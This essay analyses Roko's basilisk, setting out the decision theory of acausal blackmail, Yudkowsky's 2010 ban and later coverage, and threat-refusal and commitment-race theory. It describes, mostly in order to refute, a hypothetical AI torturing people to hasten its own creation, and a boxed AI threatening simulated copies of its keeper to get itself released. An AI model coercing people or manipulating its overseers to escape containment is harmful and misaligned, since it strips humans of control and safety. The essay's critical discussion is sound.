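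Under causal decision theory the left side is always zero. By the time the AI exists, people have either helped or not, and nothing it does can change that, so punishment is a pure waste. Yudkowsky called this the "most blatant obstacle" to the basilisk when he discussed it on Reddit in 2014. He did not rest his case on it, because he had built TDT to escape the same reasoning in the prisoner's dilemma. An AI following updateless decision theory (UDT) would go through with the punishment if that policy did better by the original odds, just as it would pay Omega after the coin fell tails. (UDT suits Roko's argument better than TDT does. The AI will know who gave and who didn't, and a TDT agent that takes those facts as given, as it does the coin toss, has nothing left to gain.)

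Everything then depends on whether h is larger than e, and this in turn depends on two things. One is how well people can tell what the AI's policy is. Let t be the chance that someone concludes that the AI will punish when it really will, and f the chance that they conclude this when it won't. The other is what they do about it. Let g be the probability that they help if they expect punishment, and g₀ the probability that they help if they don't. Then:

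h − e = (t − f) × (g − g₀)

If either bracket is zero, punishing gains the AI nothing, however large b is.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 informed people would help without any threat. Each helper adds 100 units of value for the AI, and each punishment subtracts 1.

| How people behave | Helpers if the AI punishes | Helpers if it doesn't | Value of extra help | Cost of punishing | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
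| They know the AI's policy, and half give in to a threat | 500 | 100 | 40,000 | 500 | 39,500 |
| Half would give in, but they can only guess at the policy, and 30% guess that it punishes | 220 | 220 | 0 | 780 | −780 |
| They know the policy but ignore threats | 100 | 100 | 0 | 900 | −900 |
| They know the policy, and a threat puts most helpers off | 40 | 100 | −6,000 | 960 | −6,960 |

The first row, Alice and Bob, shows why the argument wasn't simply a mistake about time. If people could read the AI's policy, even a weak response to it would make the punishment worthwhile for the AI. With these numbers, nine extra helpers per thousand people would be enough to make it worthwhile to punish everybody else.

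Yudkowsky's angry 2010 comment on the post relied on the third row. He saw an "obvious equilibrium" in which you accept every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignore every attempt at acausal blackmail. A blackmailer who accurately predicts that you won't give in has no reason to threaten you. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody had yet proved this within TDT. Whether a rational agent can always refuse is a harder question, but a person can ignore the threat without a proof.

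In the fourth row, people react to the threat by refusing to build the AI. The threat then makes the AI less likely to exist, so an AI that could foresee this reaction would not make the threat. Roko's conclusion therefore works against his first premise, because the more people take his advice, the less reason the AI has to do what he feared.

The science fiction writer Charles Stross disputed the value of b. He argued that an AI that grew by repeatedly improving a much simpler "seed" program would owe very little to any particular person who lived before it. He compared punishing such people to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for not foreseeing her descendants. If each helper were worth 1 unit instead of 100, punishing would lose 100 units even in the first row. Roko's answer was that so many future lives are at stake that even a slight influence is worth a great deal.

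### Fear without knowledge

The second row best describes real people. Some help because they are frightened, but they would be just as frightened if the AI did not intend to punish anyone.

Yudkowsky made this objection in 2010, writing that he doubted anyone foolish enough to think about such blackmailers knew them in "sufficient detail" to be at risk. He was not sure that he did himself. In 2014 he went further, saying that nobody on Earth knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even if they tried. Elsewhere that year he compared the basilisk to the Necronomicon, the forbidden book in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. His point was that, even granting everything else, you would need to know a good deal about the monster Cthulhu before it took an interest in your soul.

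RationalWiki compares a person modelling a superintelligence to an ant modelling a human. Human brains evolved to predict other people, and when people use the same abilities to imagine a superintelligence, they are likely to project their own fears onto it. Also, no one in 2010 could read the AI's code the way FairBot reads its opponent's.

A defender can reply that the model need not be good. In the second row t and f are both 30%. If t were about 32%, punishing would be worthwhile for the AI, because it takes so few resources in this example. That slight difference might come from abstract reasoning. Perhaps punishing is the correct policy for such an AI, and a careful person can work this out just as the AI can, in the way that Hofstadter's schoolchildren reach the same answer to a long division problem.

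This is the best defence of the basilisk, and Yudkowsky's other main objection addresses it. The AI would do best if people believed the threat and helped, and it then punished nobody. In the second row, that policy gets the same 220 helpers and saves 780 units. Anyone carefully working out the AI's best policy has to consider this option too. To expect punishment, they would need evidence that the AI will not quietly let everybody off, and abstract reasoning about what benefits the AI suggests that it will. Yudkowsky thought that two AIs that know each other very well and badly want to cooperate might overcome this difficulty, but he could see no reason for a human to work hard at giving a blackmailer an incentive to carry out its threats.

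A commenter on Bensinger's post thought that this objection contradicted LessWrong's own views. He started from three premises that he took to be Yudkowsky's: a future AI will be able to torture people, even dead ones; it will have broadly utilitarian values; and it will take one box in Newcomb's problem. He argued that Roko's conclusion follows from these premises, because an AI that gets people's help by making them fear punishment, and then saves the resources it would have used to punish them, is acting like someone who takes both boxes.

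Bensinger answered that an agent using TDT takes one box because it cannot fool Omega. If it could trick Omega into expecting one box and then take both, it would. People living before the AI are very poor predictors of it, so the AI can be a one-boxer and still have no reason to carry out a threat that nobody can check. Bensinger has the stronger argument, since one-boxing is profitable only when the prediction is accurate.

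The same commenter argued that humans cannot reliably precommit to ignoring threats, and that an AI could decide to disregard any such precommitment. Bensinger replied that people follow no decision theory consistently, and that they sometimes give in to ordinary blackmail and sometimes resist it. Roko's argument works only if rationality requires giving in or some human weakness makes it inevitable, and Roko had shown neither. The dispute over who commits first is a serious problem in the theory of threats, but settling it in the AI's favour would not make Roko's argument work, because a commitment influences only those who can detect it.

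An AI that already exists may have ordinary reasons to punish, such as deterring people who are still trying to stop it or building a reputation for carrying out threats. None of the objections so far applies to these reasons. But they require no acausal reasoning, because the AI is influencing people who can see what it does.

### Would a benevolent AI do it?

Roko's AI is supposed to punish people because it is benevolent. More than 150,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might have saved most of them, so RationalWiki explains the punishment as a way to make the AI arrive sooner. If threatening a few thousand donors made it arrive one day earlier, a utilitarian could weigh the lives saved that day against the suffering of the donors who still gave too little.

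Yudkowsky rejected this premise. He put the probability that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping it at about zero, and said that if he had expected a particular design to do so, he would have built a different one. "What kind of monster or idiot do people take me for?" he asked. Most people object to blackmail and torture, so an AI that followed their extrapolated wishes should object too.

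That reply is weaker than it sounds, because nobody knows what people would want after such an extrapolation. Yudkowsky had argued in 2007 that it would be better to torture one person for 50 years than to let a sufficiently enormous number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye. The commenter who defended the basilisk cited one of his slogans, "shut up and multiply". But as Bensinger pointed out, someone can accept torture when it is the only way to prevent something worse without expecting an AI to face that choice.

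A superintelligence would be unlikely to have so few options. It could let people believe in a threat without carrying it out, which would get their help without causing suffering. It could also promise rewards to those who helped. A benevolent AI would give up very little by rewarding people, since it wants them to live well anyway, while punishing them would use resources and cause harm it wants to avoid. People couldn't verify a reward in advance any more easily than a punishment, so promising rewards wouldn't make the acausal part of the argument work. But if that part did work, a benevolent AI would have no reason to choose punishment over reward.

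The popular version with a hostile AI doesn't need this premise. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips could also make more of them if people built it sooner, and that goal doesn't rule out torture. But the hostile version makes the last premise much harder to defend, because there are countless possible hostile AIs and no reason to obey one over the others.

### The copy in the simulation

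In many retellings the victim is a simulation, so the AI can punish people who died long before it was built. According to RationalWiki, the whole argument fails here for anyone who doesn't regard a copy as themselves. Yudkowsky holds that an exact copy of you is you, and that neither of you is the original. On his view, you should fear the copy's pain as you fear your own. West Coast Stat Views takes the opposite view and asks why anyone should be terrified that somebody may build a simulation in which a character based on them suffers.

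The threat does not depend on the disputed theory of identity. Roko described the people in hell as "current existential risk reducers", and anyone who was young in 2010 could hope to be alive when the AI arrived, so the AI could punish the original person instead of a copy. A threat can also be against someone other than the person who receives it. Mitchell Porter, a LessWrong user, invented an AI called Egbert that will torture puppies unless a man named Tom buys the complete works of the science fiction writer Robert Sheckley. This threat gives Tom a reason to comply as long as he cares about puppies. Similarly, somebody who thinks that a copy would be a different person might still pay to spare that person from torture.

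Using simulated copies to reach the dead causes problems for the rest of the argument. To rebuild a dead donor accurately, the AI would need an enormous amount of information that no longer exists. If it could recover that information, it could also bring back the people who died before it was built. Their deaths would then be much less of a loss, so the AI would have a weaker humanitarian motive to punish anyone for the delay, and the fourth premise depends on that motive.

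A different use of simulations, which Armstrong described in February 2010, makes the threat stronger. An AI locked in a box tells its keeper that it will simulate many copies of the keeper and torture them unless the keeper lets it out, and that the keeper may already be one of the copies. Roko did not use this argument, though others later attached it to the basilisk. It gives the victim a direct reason to obey, as Nelson's plan gave the rogue AI, because a simulated keeper who refuses will suffer for it, but it gives the AI no new reason to punish. The AI still needs the original keeper's choice to depend on what it really does to the copies, and if the keeper can't tell whether it is bluffing, it can save resources by bluffing. An AI that does not yet exist also can't talk to its victim or offer evidence, as an AI in a box can.

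### Rival AIs

Yudkowsky pointed out in the original discussion that it was just as reasonable to imagine an AI with the opposite policy, one that would punish you for giving in to blackmail rather than for giving too little. If the two threats are equally likely and equally severe, they cancel out.

The possible AIs need not be equally likely, and Roko had a reason to single out his. People at the Singularity Institute were discussing CEV as a goal for an AI, while nobody was planning to build a machine that would punish donors to the institute. But a plan to use CEV supports Roko's AI over its rivals only if the fourth premise is true, because the plan itself does not include blackmail. An AI that reflects what people want might act on the common human wish to see blackmailers fail. Yudkowsky suggested in 2010 that a friendly AI would probably act to cancel out the effects of any real acausal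 blackmail, so that nobody would have a motive to attempt it.

In the comments on Bensinger's post, one user turned the rivalry into an auction. If Roko's basilisk offers only to spare those who help, a competitor called Roko's Judge can offer them a reward as well. Roko's Discounter offers the same terms for a small fee instead of a lifetime's income. Roko's Benefactor drops the punishments, and most people would rather help that one. Another user replied that Roko's Deceiver would win, since an AI that does not intend to keep its promises can promise anything. The auction has the same flaw as the basilisk, because the bidders don't exist yet and nobody can hear their bids. But it does show that considering only one bidder is arbitrary.

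The basilisk would be in a similar position to its victims. It could not rule out that a more powerful AI was simulating it to see whether it would torture people, and would punish it if it did.

### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that you should live as a Christian even if you doubt that God exists. You would give up something finite for a possible infinite reward, so any chance above zero that God exists is reason enough. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, Singler (2018) compares this argument with Roko's and treats thought experiments like Roko's as implicit religion, meaning commitments that take a religious form without belonging to a religion.

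Roko's argument closely resembles Pascal's wager, but there are differences. Roko's donors would have to give up all their disposable income, and the punishment he described is terrible but not infinite. Pascal also offered heaven, while the donors could hope only to avoid punishment. The usual objection to Pascal is that there are many possible gods. One of them might punish people who pretend to believe for the sake of a reward, and the wager gives no reason to ignore that god. Likewise, a future AI might hate its existence and take revenge on its makers, like the computer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream". In 2020 Roko compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager and said that the many-gods objection defeats both.

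In 2010 Roko had thought the danger much more likely. His post addressed readers who "only" gave it a probability of 1%, and that December he wrote that the chance of harm was small but "more like 1/500 type numbers". At those odds the basilisk would be an ordinary serious risk, which people could debate without any special principle for tiny probabilities. When someone in the original discussion objected that even one in a billion was too high, Roko changed his argument, replying that with 10⁵⁰ lives at stake, the benefit of making extinction slightly less likely could outweigh odds of one in a billion.

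That reply has the form of Pascal's mugging, a problem Yudkowsky had described on Overcoming Bias. A stranger asks you for a few dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people. You don't believe him, but he can always name a number so large that multiplying it by the tiny probability that he is telling the truth still gives an enormous expected loss. RationalWiki cites the case as a warning against letting huge but improbable consequences distort your judgement. Yudkowsky also thought that paying would be absurd, but he presented the case as an unsolved problem because he had no satisfactory rule that explained why.

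It is hard to dismiss the basilisk only because it is improbable. Even if each of the six premises has an independent one-in-ten chance of being true, which gives the argument a one-in-a-million chance of being sound, Roko can reply by raising the stakes again.

A better answer follows from the formula for h − e. Pascal's God judges people whether or not the wager would have moved them. Roko's AI has a motive to punish only if its real policy changes what people do, so it has no motive to punish people who can't detect that policy or who ignore it, however high the stakes. An AI might still punish people for no gain, but Roko's argument gives no reason to think it would be more likely to torture those who refused to help than those who obeyed.

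## The deletion, the ban and the press coverage, 2010–2015

Yudkowsky and other LessWrong users objected to Roko's post. Yudkowsky also deleted it, and the site's rules banned discussion of the argument for the next five years.

In his first comment, Yudkowsky told Roko "Listen to me very closely, you idiot" and switched to capitals several times. He justified a ban on the grounds that the post might give people "horrible nightmares" and might give distant superintelligences a motive to carry out blackmail against anybody foolish enough to think about them in detail. He doubted that anyone knew enough to be in danger, but he was disheartened that people clever enough to come up with "a genuinely dangerous thought" lacked the sense to keep quiet about it.

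According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky deleted the post and the whole discussion within four hours. In a second notice, he claimed that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He added that this would be enough reason to remove it even if everything in it was false, which he hoped it was. He told users to drop the subject and said he would ban any comment that raised it again.

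Yudkowsky had not banned Roko, but Roko left the site and deleted everything he had written there. He came back briefly in December 2010, in a thread about research careers. He wrote that he wished he had never followed the link that first led him to transhumanism, the movement to enhance humans through technology. He also regretted acquiring mental tools that could do him so much harm in a careless moment. The same comment contained his estimate of 1 in 500, which makes Roko the best-documented case of someone who took the basilisk seriously.

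### The protests of 2010

By the autumn, users were debating the deletion more than Roko's argument. In September, a user who had been helping the Singularity Institute wrote that its people had gone from "nerdy-but-fun" to "scary-cult-like-weirdos" as soon as he read Roko's article and thought about Yudkowsky's reaction.

In December the same user threatened to email right-wing bloggers every time he saw LessWrong censor a post. He hoped the emails would make some harmful regulation more likely, and so very slightly increase the chance of a worldwide catastrophe. Other users took the threat seriously, but Yudkowsky did not give in. This was ordinary blackmail, since the user could watch the site and send the emails, but Yudkowsky responded as he had told readers to respond to acausal blackmail. The user's account of the episode, posted on 10 December, was titled "How To Lose 100 Karma In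 6 Hours" (karma is a user's total of votes from other readers).

Others objected more calmly. When Yudkowsky asked one critic whether he and several long-standing members were supposed to be "really stupid" about something obvious, the critic replied that the two of them probably agreed about how dangerous the idea was but disagreed about the harm done by censorship. The critic thought censorship made research on friendly AI look like a joke and its leading scholar look ridiculous, and made it slightly more likely that an AI designer would overlook the flaw Roko had described. The critic also noticed that the ban's opponents came mostly from outside Yudkowsky's circle at the institute, and suggested that Yudkowsky's position there was distorting his estimate of the harm.

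A defender of the ban answered that Yudkowsky had earned enough credibility on other topics for readers to trust him on this one, and that if he was right, explaining his reasons would do harm. Another user listed brilliant people with strange beliefs, including the logician Kurt Gödel, who was terrified of being poisoned by refrigerator gases. The defender replied that such a list proves that clever people can be wrong, not that Yudkowsky was likely to be wrong here. The exchange could go no further because neither side was allowed to examine the banned argument.

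The ban also hurt the people it was supposed to protect. Moderators sometimes went through old threads and removed any discussion of the basilisk, which usually meant removing refutations of it. People who were seriously frightened by the idea then had trouble finding the arguments against it.

### How the story spread

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a paragraph to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. It said that one idea was so horrible that Yudkowsky had to censor it for the sake of people's sanity, and that LessWrong's rationalists "really do believe that", which the editor had inferred from Yudkowsky's comments. RationalWiki was almost the only place that discussed the subject, so distressed LessWrong readers began emailing its editors for help, and the editors responded by writing a separate article.

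People on LessWrong at first called Roko's text "the Forbidden Post". A commenter on the original thread compared it to the "basilisk", a deadly image in a science fiction story, and in February 2011 another user coined the name "Roko's basilisk". The name first appeared in Google's search statistics in late 2012.

In July of that year BetaBeat, the New York Observer's technology site, reported a rumour that LessWrong had removed the thread after a reader had a nervous breakdown. Wikipedia later published a stronger version, that Yudkowsky himself had said the post gave "some readers" nervous breakdowns. A former Wikipedia administrator found that none of the three sources cited for this sentence supported it, and traced the story to Roko's remark about a person with nightmares. That explanation leaves out Yudkowsky's second notice, in which he did claim psychological damage to more than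 one reader, though such damage could be much less serious than a breakdown.

In early 2013, Yudkowsky opened a Reddit thread where LessWrong users could discuss banned subjects. He took part, but mostly told people their arguments were flawed without explaining why. He also tried to rename the basilisk "the Babyfucker".

Outside LessWrong, the ban had become a standing joke. In June 2014, a commenter in the MetaFilter thread *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* accused the community of claiming to respect rationality while worshipping its leaders and its "techno-Gods". On 17 July, Slate published David Auerbach's "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", which brought the story to a much larger audience.

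The webcomic xkcd followed on 21 November with a strip about the AI-box experiment, a game in which one player plays a confined AI and tries to talk the other into releasing it. The basilisk appeared only in the text shown when a reader hovers over the image. Yudkowsky responded on Reddit's xkcd forum with twelve paragraphs attacking RationalWiki, which the strip had not mentioned. The moderators removed his comment, telling him to keep his "personal vendetta" off their forum, and later restored an edited version.

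Many of the LessWrong users who discussed this in *xkcd on the AI box experiment* thought he was making things worse. One drafted a shorter, more cheerful reply for him, admitting that he had overreacted and pointing people to his better work. Another proposed selling plush basilisks to raise money for MIRI. A third thought he had no right to complain that people learned about the basilisk from RationalWiki after he had removed the original source.

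The same thread revealed another round of bans, in which several people had been expelled without warning from a LessWrong Facebook group a few months earlier. One of them had noticed that he and others who were expelled had taken part in threads about the Slate article. Yudkowsky explained that he had been removing everyone whose comments he considered stupid, and that people mocking the basilisk were only one of his targets, though "a perfectly legitimate" one. A user replied that the basilisk affair should have taught him that censorship has downsides.

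On 5 October 2015, Bensinger told LessWrong users that the ban was no longer in effect and pointed them to a new page about the basilisk on the site's wiki. Moderators could still remove discussions of very low quality.

### Yudkowsky's explanation in 2010 and in 2014

After the Slate article, Yudkowsky explained his motives at length on Reddit. He regretted shouting at Roko and later called removing the post "a huge mistake", but he stood by the principle behind the deletion.

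| | His comments in July 2010 | His account in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | Roko's post might give superintelligences a motive for blackmail | Some unknown variant of Roko's idea might work |
| Roko's own scenario | Probably harmless, because nobody knows enough detail | Obviously wrong, because no AI based on CEV would do this |
| Distress among readers | Reason enough to remove the post | Hardly mentioned |
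| What Roko did wrong | Showed off a clever idea instead of keeping quiet | Published something that he himself believed would harm readers |

The two accounts agree on how confident he was. In 2010 he wrote that Roko had "potentially" increased the motive for blackmail, and that people should be extremely conservative about doing this. He did not endorse the argument, and in the same comment he gave his main reason for thinking it would fail, which was the policy of ignoring all acausal blackmail.

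In 2014 he said that he had automatically dropped the part about CEV and reacted to the whole family of similar threats. His 2010 comment also supports this claim, which might otherwise look like an excuse. In it he referred to "distant" blackmailers and expected a friendly AI to cancel out their influence. He would not have written that if he had thought the friendly AI would be the blackmailer.

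The accounts differ over the source of the danger. In his 2010 comments, Yudkowsky never mentioned a variant, and he described Roko's post itself as what might give superintelligences a motive. Readers could not have known from these comments that he considered the scenario obviously wrong. In 2014 he admitted that it had been an error not to make clear that his shouting didn't mean he thought Roko was right.

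In 2010, Yudkowsky thought that psychological damage alone justified the deletion, but in 2014 he said he had deleted the post for fear of an unknown variant. The earlier reason is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on any view about decision theory. A moderator can remove a post because it is giving somebody nightmares, much as another forum might remove graphic descriptions of suicide.

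Yudkowsky wrote the 2014 account after four years of ridicule, so he had a motive to play down any alarm he had felt. But his behaviour at the time suggests that he had not invented the worry about variants. He explained "with some reluctance" why he thought the basilisk failed, because somebody might then see how to repair it, and he withheld other objections for the same reason.

### What LessWrong users believed

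Roko's report that one person at the Singularity Institute was terrified is second-hand and anonymous. A LessWrong regular later wrote that the most upset person had very strong emotions and tended towards anxiety and obsession, but presented this only as an impression. RationalWiki's editors, who had access to the deleted thread, report that it contained extensive refutations as well as complaints from some commenters that reading the post had put them in greater danger.

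The emails to RationalWiki are better evidence of distress, because several editors received them and responded by adding advice for frightened readers. The article doesn't give a number, though, and only worried people had a reason to write. Michael Anissimov, the institute's former advocacy director, wrote in December 2013 that people were "foolish" not to take the basilisk seriously. Gwern Branwen, a prolific writer and long-time LessWrong user, thought only a few users took it very seriously. He was amused that outsiders seemed to know exactly who was affected without ever having met such a person.

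In his 2015 account, Bensinger denied that LessWrong users generally accepted the argument. He blamed the ban for the impression that they did, because it prevented them from explaining what they thought. One commenter replied that although hardly anyone accepted Roko's argument exactly as he had written it, many users found something similar plausible.

The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* provides the only figures. The survey ran from 24 March to 1 May 2016 and received 3,083 responses from current and former LessWrong readers, about half of whom answered the questions on the basilisk in detail. Of the 1,469 who said whether they thought Roko's argument was correct, 1,055 (71.8%) said no and 75 (5.1%) said yes. The other 339 (23.1%) thought it was correct but, for other reasons, did not think its conclusions applied. The commenter therefore had a point, since more than a quarter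 saw some merit in the reasoning, though few accepted it outright.

Even the 5% may be too high. A few per cent of the people who take any survey will agree to almost anything, and eight of the 75 had already said that they didn't know what the basilisk was. But a believer might have hidden their belief or skipped the survey.

The survey also asked for the longest time that people had spent worrying about the basilisk.

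| Longest period of worry | Respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 714 |
| A few seconds to a minute | 535 |
| An hour | 176 |
| A day to a week | 80 |
| A month or more | 13 |

Of the 804 people who had ever worried, 711 had never worried for more than an hour, while 93 had worried for at least a day, and four of those 93 for years. Respondents chose to take part six years after the deletion, so the survey can't show how many people were frightened in July 2010. Anyone whom the basilisk had driven away from LessWrong was also less likely to respond. Still, the results make it hard to believe either that the basilisk terrified the community or that it troubled nobody.

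### What Slate and RationalWiki got right and wrong

Auerbach told Slate's readers, fairly accurately, that Yudkowsky censored the basilisk because he considered the idea itself dangerous, not because he expected the basilisk to exist. Auerbach also saw that a blackmailer's incentive depends on whether its victims will give in.

Auerbach went wrong when he turned from Yudkowsky to the community. He claimed that at least some LessWrong members believed every premise of the argument, but gave no example. He also wrote as if committing yourself to timeless decision theory were enough to make you a target. Nobody had shown that the theory requires giving in to threats, and Yudkowsky, who invented it, had said in 2010 that the right response was to ignore them. Auerbach even described victims as making "the two-box deal" with the basilisk, although timeless decision theory recommends taking one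 box.

His most insulting line came from a friend, who suggested that believing in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism". In the 2016 survey, autistic respondents were somewhat more likely than others to have felt anxious about it. But the difference was much larger for respondents with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder, so a tendency to worry is a better explanation.

RationalWiki deserves credit for keeping copies of the post, Yudkowsky's comments and many later deletions. Its article correctly identifies the AI as friendly, includes the lottery ticket that most retellings leave out, and makes clear that neither Yudkowsky nor LessWrong endorses the argument.

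The site wrongly inferred from the ban that users believed the argument, and it also wrongly presented the basilisk as a way of raising money. The survey offers a little indirect evidence on the second claim. People who had worried about the basilisk were about twice as likely as others to have donated to MIRI. The survey's author suspected that a more general concern about AI led to both the donations and the worry, but the data cannot separate that concern from worry about the basilisk. Respondents who thought the argument was correct made up about 5% of the total and had given about 5% of the money.

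RationalWiki also misread the survey. Its article cites the 20.6% who reported anxiety as a sign of "ongoing concern" six years later, but that figure is the share who had ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk. On a separate question about whether they were worrying about it now, 29 of 1,611 respondents said yes, and another 60 said yes but only because they worried about everything.

### What the ban says about the community

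The ban was the critics' best evidence that Yudkowsky thought the basilisk, or something like it, had a real chance of being dangerous. People often posted far-fetched extensions of local ideas on LessWrong, and other users voted them down and forgot them, but Yudkowsky treated this one differently. Several commenters on Bensinger's 2015 post made this argument, and Yudkowsky had largely conceded it in his own account in 2014.

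It is less clear what the ban shows about the site's other users. One person could close a subject for five years, and some users would defer to him without hearing his reasons. Those are fair criticisms of a community devoted to thinking for oneself. But other users protested almost immediately, and many of the comments that moderators removed were attempts to refute the argument. Most of the site's users rejected it, so West Coast Stat Views goes further than this evidence allows when it calls the basilisk a "belief" that comes from Yudkowsky's website and then cites his ban.

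### The case for keeping quiet

An information hazard is true or possibly true information whose spread can cause harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified such hazards in "Information Hazards: A Typology of Potential Harms from Knowledge". Some, such as instructions for making a dangerous weapon, threaten society, while others, such as a description that sets off someone's anxiety disorder, threaten only the person who learns them. Roko's argument would belong to the second kind if it worked, because only people who had thought about it would be worth threatening.

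The name comes from David Langford's short story "BLIT" (1988), in which a man named Robbo paints a "basilisk" on walls. The image forces the human mind into thoughts it cannot think, and it kills anyone who looks at it. Yudkowsky compared spreading Roko's post to painting basilisks on walls. In the story, the people who paint basilisks are the villains, and the good characters try to erase them.

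Yudkowsky argued that if reading something cannot benefit anyone and might harm someone, even a tiny chance of harm is a reason not to publish it. His case for silence therefore does not require Roko's argument to be plausible. He applied the same reasoning to all similar ideas. He thought Roko had even less excuse, because Roko believed the argument might work and posted it anyway.

The case fails if publishing has even a modest benefit, and Roko had one in mind, which was to warn the people who wanted to build an AI around CEV that their design might lead to torture. A commenter in 2015 thought that anyone who sincerely believed this should tell as many people as possible. Bensinger replied that Roko could have criticised utilitarian AI with a different example, one that Roko himself would have considered safe for readers. Such an example could have supported a general attack on utilitarianism,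 but it would not have alerted anyone to the particular fault Roko thought he had found.

Another commenter defended Yudkowsky by comparing him to a safety engineer. The commenter said that a good programmer who can't find a hole in a program still adds protection in case there is one, and that German nuclear power stations train even office workers to avoid paper cuts, to foster a habit of caution. Someone replied that programs become safer when many experts examine them, which a ban on discussion prevents. The commenter answered that public discussion is more like running untested code on a critical system than like having experts inspect it. Yudkowsky's rule was stricter than either comparison suggests. He thought that experts should not even explain in public why a proposed hazard fails, so anyone following his rule could not reassure people who had already heard of the hazard.

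Secrecy was also unlikely to work for long. Armstrong had described acausal blackmail on the same site four months before Roko's post, so the main ingredient was already public. Bostrom warned that often "the best response is no response", because trying to suppress something draws attention to it, which is known as the Streisand effect. Bensinger thought the ban was a poor strategy whether or not Roko's argument could be repaired. If somebody might have repaired it, Yudkowsky should not have drawn attention to it by scolding Roko in public. If nobody could, a long ban was a bad way to teach people about real hazards.

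One user cautioned against concluding from the basilisk that censorship always fails, because nobody hears about the cases in which it succeeds. His example was Reddit's technology forum, where a program removed every post about the carmaker Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. The moderators there hadn't announced the removals, whereas Yudkowsky warned of the danger in capital letters beneath a post that people had already read, and then kept visibly deleting comments.

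The ban also affected which ideas about acausal trade people discussed. In a write-in answer included in the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*, one respondent complained that most people, on LessWrong and elsewhere, were so fixated on how ridiculous the basilisk was that they failed to consider more plausible ideas of the same kind.

In the survey, 323 respondents said they had read Roko's argument in his post, which LessWrong had hosted for only a few hours but which survived in copies elsewhere. Almost as many, 314, said they had read it on RationalWiki, and 234 on LessWrong's own wiki, which by then had a page explaining it.

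## Whether a rational agent can refuse threats

The usual answer to the basilisk is Yudkowsky's policy of accepting good acausal trades and ignoring all acausal blackmail. The basic argument for ignoring threats depends on assumptions about whoever makes them, and most later research is about what happens when those assumptions are false.

### The case for never paying

Suppose a blackmailer can demand $10 from you. If you refuse, he can do $50 worth of damage to you, which costs him $2.

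| What happens | Blackmailer | You |
|---|---|---|
| He makes no threat | $0 | $0 |
| He threatens and you pay | +$10 | −$10 |
| He threatens, you refuse, and he does the damage | −$2 | −$50 |

If the threatener has bound himself to carry out any threat he makes, paying saves you $40 once he has threatened you. Without that commitment, he would have no reason to spend the $2. But if he can predict your response before he decides whether to threaten you, you lose $10 if you always pay and nothing if you never pay, because he then leaves you alone.

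An agent doesn't have to refuse every time to remove the incentive to threaten it. Suppose a threatener gains 10 if the target pays and loses 2 if the target refuses. If the target pays with probability p, the threat is worth 10p − 2(1 − p) to the threatener, which is positive only when p is above 1/6. The threatener therefore has no reason to threaten anyone who pays less often than that.

Derek Parfit made a similar argument in 1984. If we could all see each other's characters, he thought, it would probably be in your interest to become someone who always ignores threats. He imagined two people on a desert island, one of whom enslaves the other by threatening to blow up the island. The slave makes himself ignore threats and goes free. One day his former master forgets about the change and threatens to set off the bomb unless the slave brings him a coconut. The slave refuses, and the bomb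 goes off. Parfit thought it was rational for the slave to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it. Defenders of functional decision theory would disagree, as they do about the bomb in MacAskill's example.

Parfit's story also shows that a blackmailer may not respond to your policy. He may have misjudged you, or committed to threatening everybody. If you can't tell which blackmailers are like this, refusing costs you $50 for each of them, while paying costs you $10 for every blackmailer of any kind. With these numbers, refusing is better only if fewer than one in five blackmailers would threaten you regardless. So even by this reasoning, never yielding to anyone, which a breakaway group known as the Zizians later adopted as a principle, is not always the best policy. An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) will refuse if it starts out expecting few indiscriminate blackmailers,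 and pay if it expects many.

### Threats and offers

An agent that accepts trades and ignores threats also has to tell them apart. A trade leaves the agent better off than it would otherwise have been, and a threat leaves it worse off if it refuses. Both definitions depend on a baseline for what would have happened otherwise, and different reasonable baselines can give different answers.

Suppose a factory owner has dumped waste into a river for twenty years. He now tells the village downstream that he will stop if it pays him $1,000 a month. He is offering the villagers cleaner water if the baseline is what normally happens, but threatening to go on poisoning them if the baseline is the clean river they are entitled to. Parfit counted something as a threat only if carrying it out would be worse for both sides, and called it a warning if it would hurt only the victim. By that test, the owner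 is giving a warning if dumping is his cheapest way to get rid of the waste.

The argument for refusing suggests another baseline, which is what the owner would do if he knew the village would never pay. If he would dump the waste anyway, refusing doesn't protect the river, and the villagers may be better off paying. If he dumps it only because he hopes for money, a reputation for refusing would have kept the river clean. This is the right baseline for deterring blackmail, but it depends on the owner's motives, which the villagers can't observe and he has reason to lie about.

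It also doesn't support ignoring every threat that is costly to carry out. Prisons are expensive, but governments would still jail a thief who was known to ignore the law, because jailing him deters other people. The thief therefore gains nothing by being impossible to deter.

### Commitment races

A blackmailer who expects you to refuse can try to commit to his threat before you commit to refusing. In *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called this contest a commitment race. He described agents who care only about the consequences of their actions as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to any credible threat, however it came about.

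The standard example is Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first driver to throw out their steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

Committing "first" here means committing before learning of others' commitments, not earlier in time. An agent of this kind adapts to every commitment it already knows about, so it does better to commit first, and may do so before it has thought carefully. Adopting UDT is like making a large number of commitments at once. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, but was later glad that he had no way to bind himself.

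Agents who only want to resist bullying can still end up in a disaster. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AIs that each commit to punishing bullies heavily. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they go to war.

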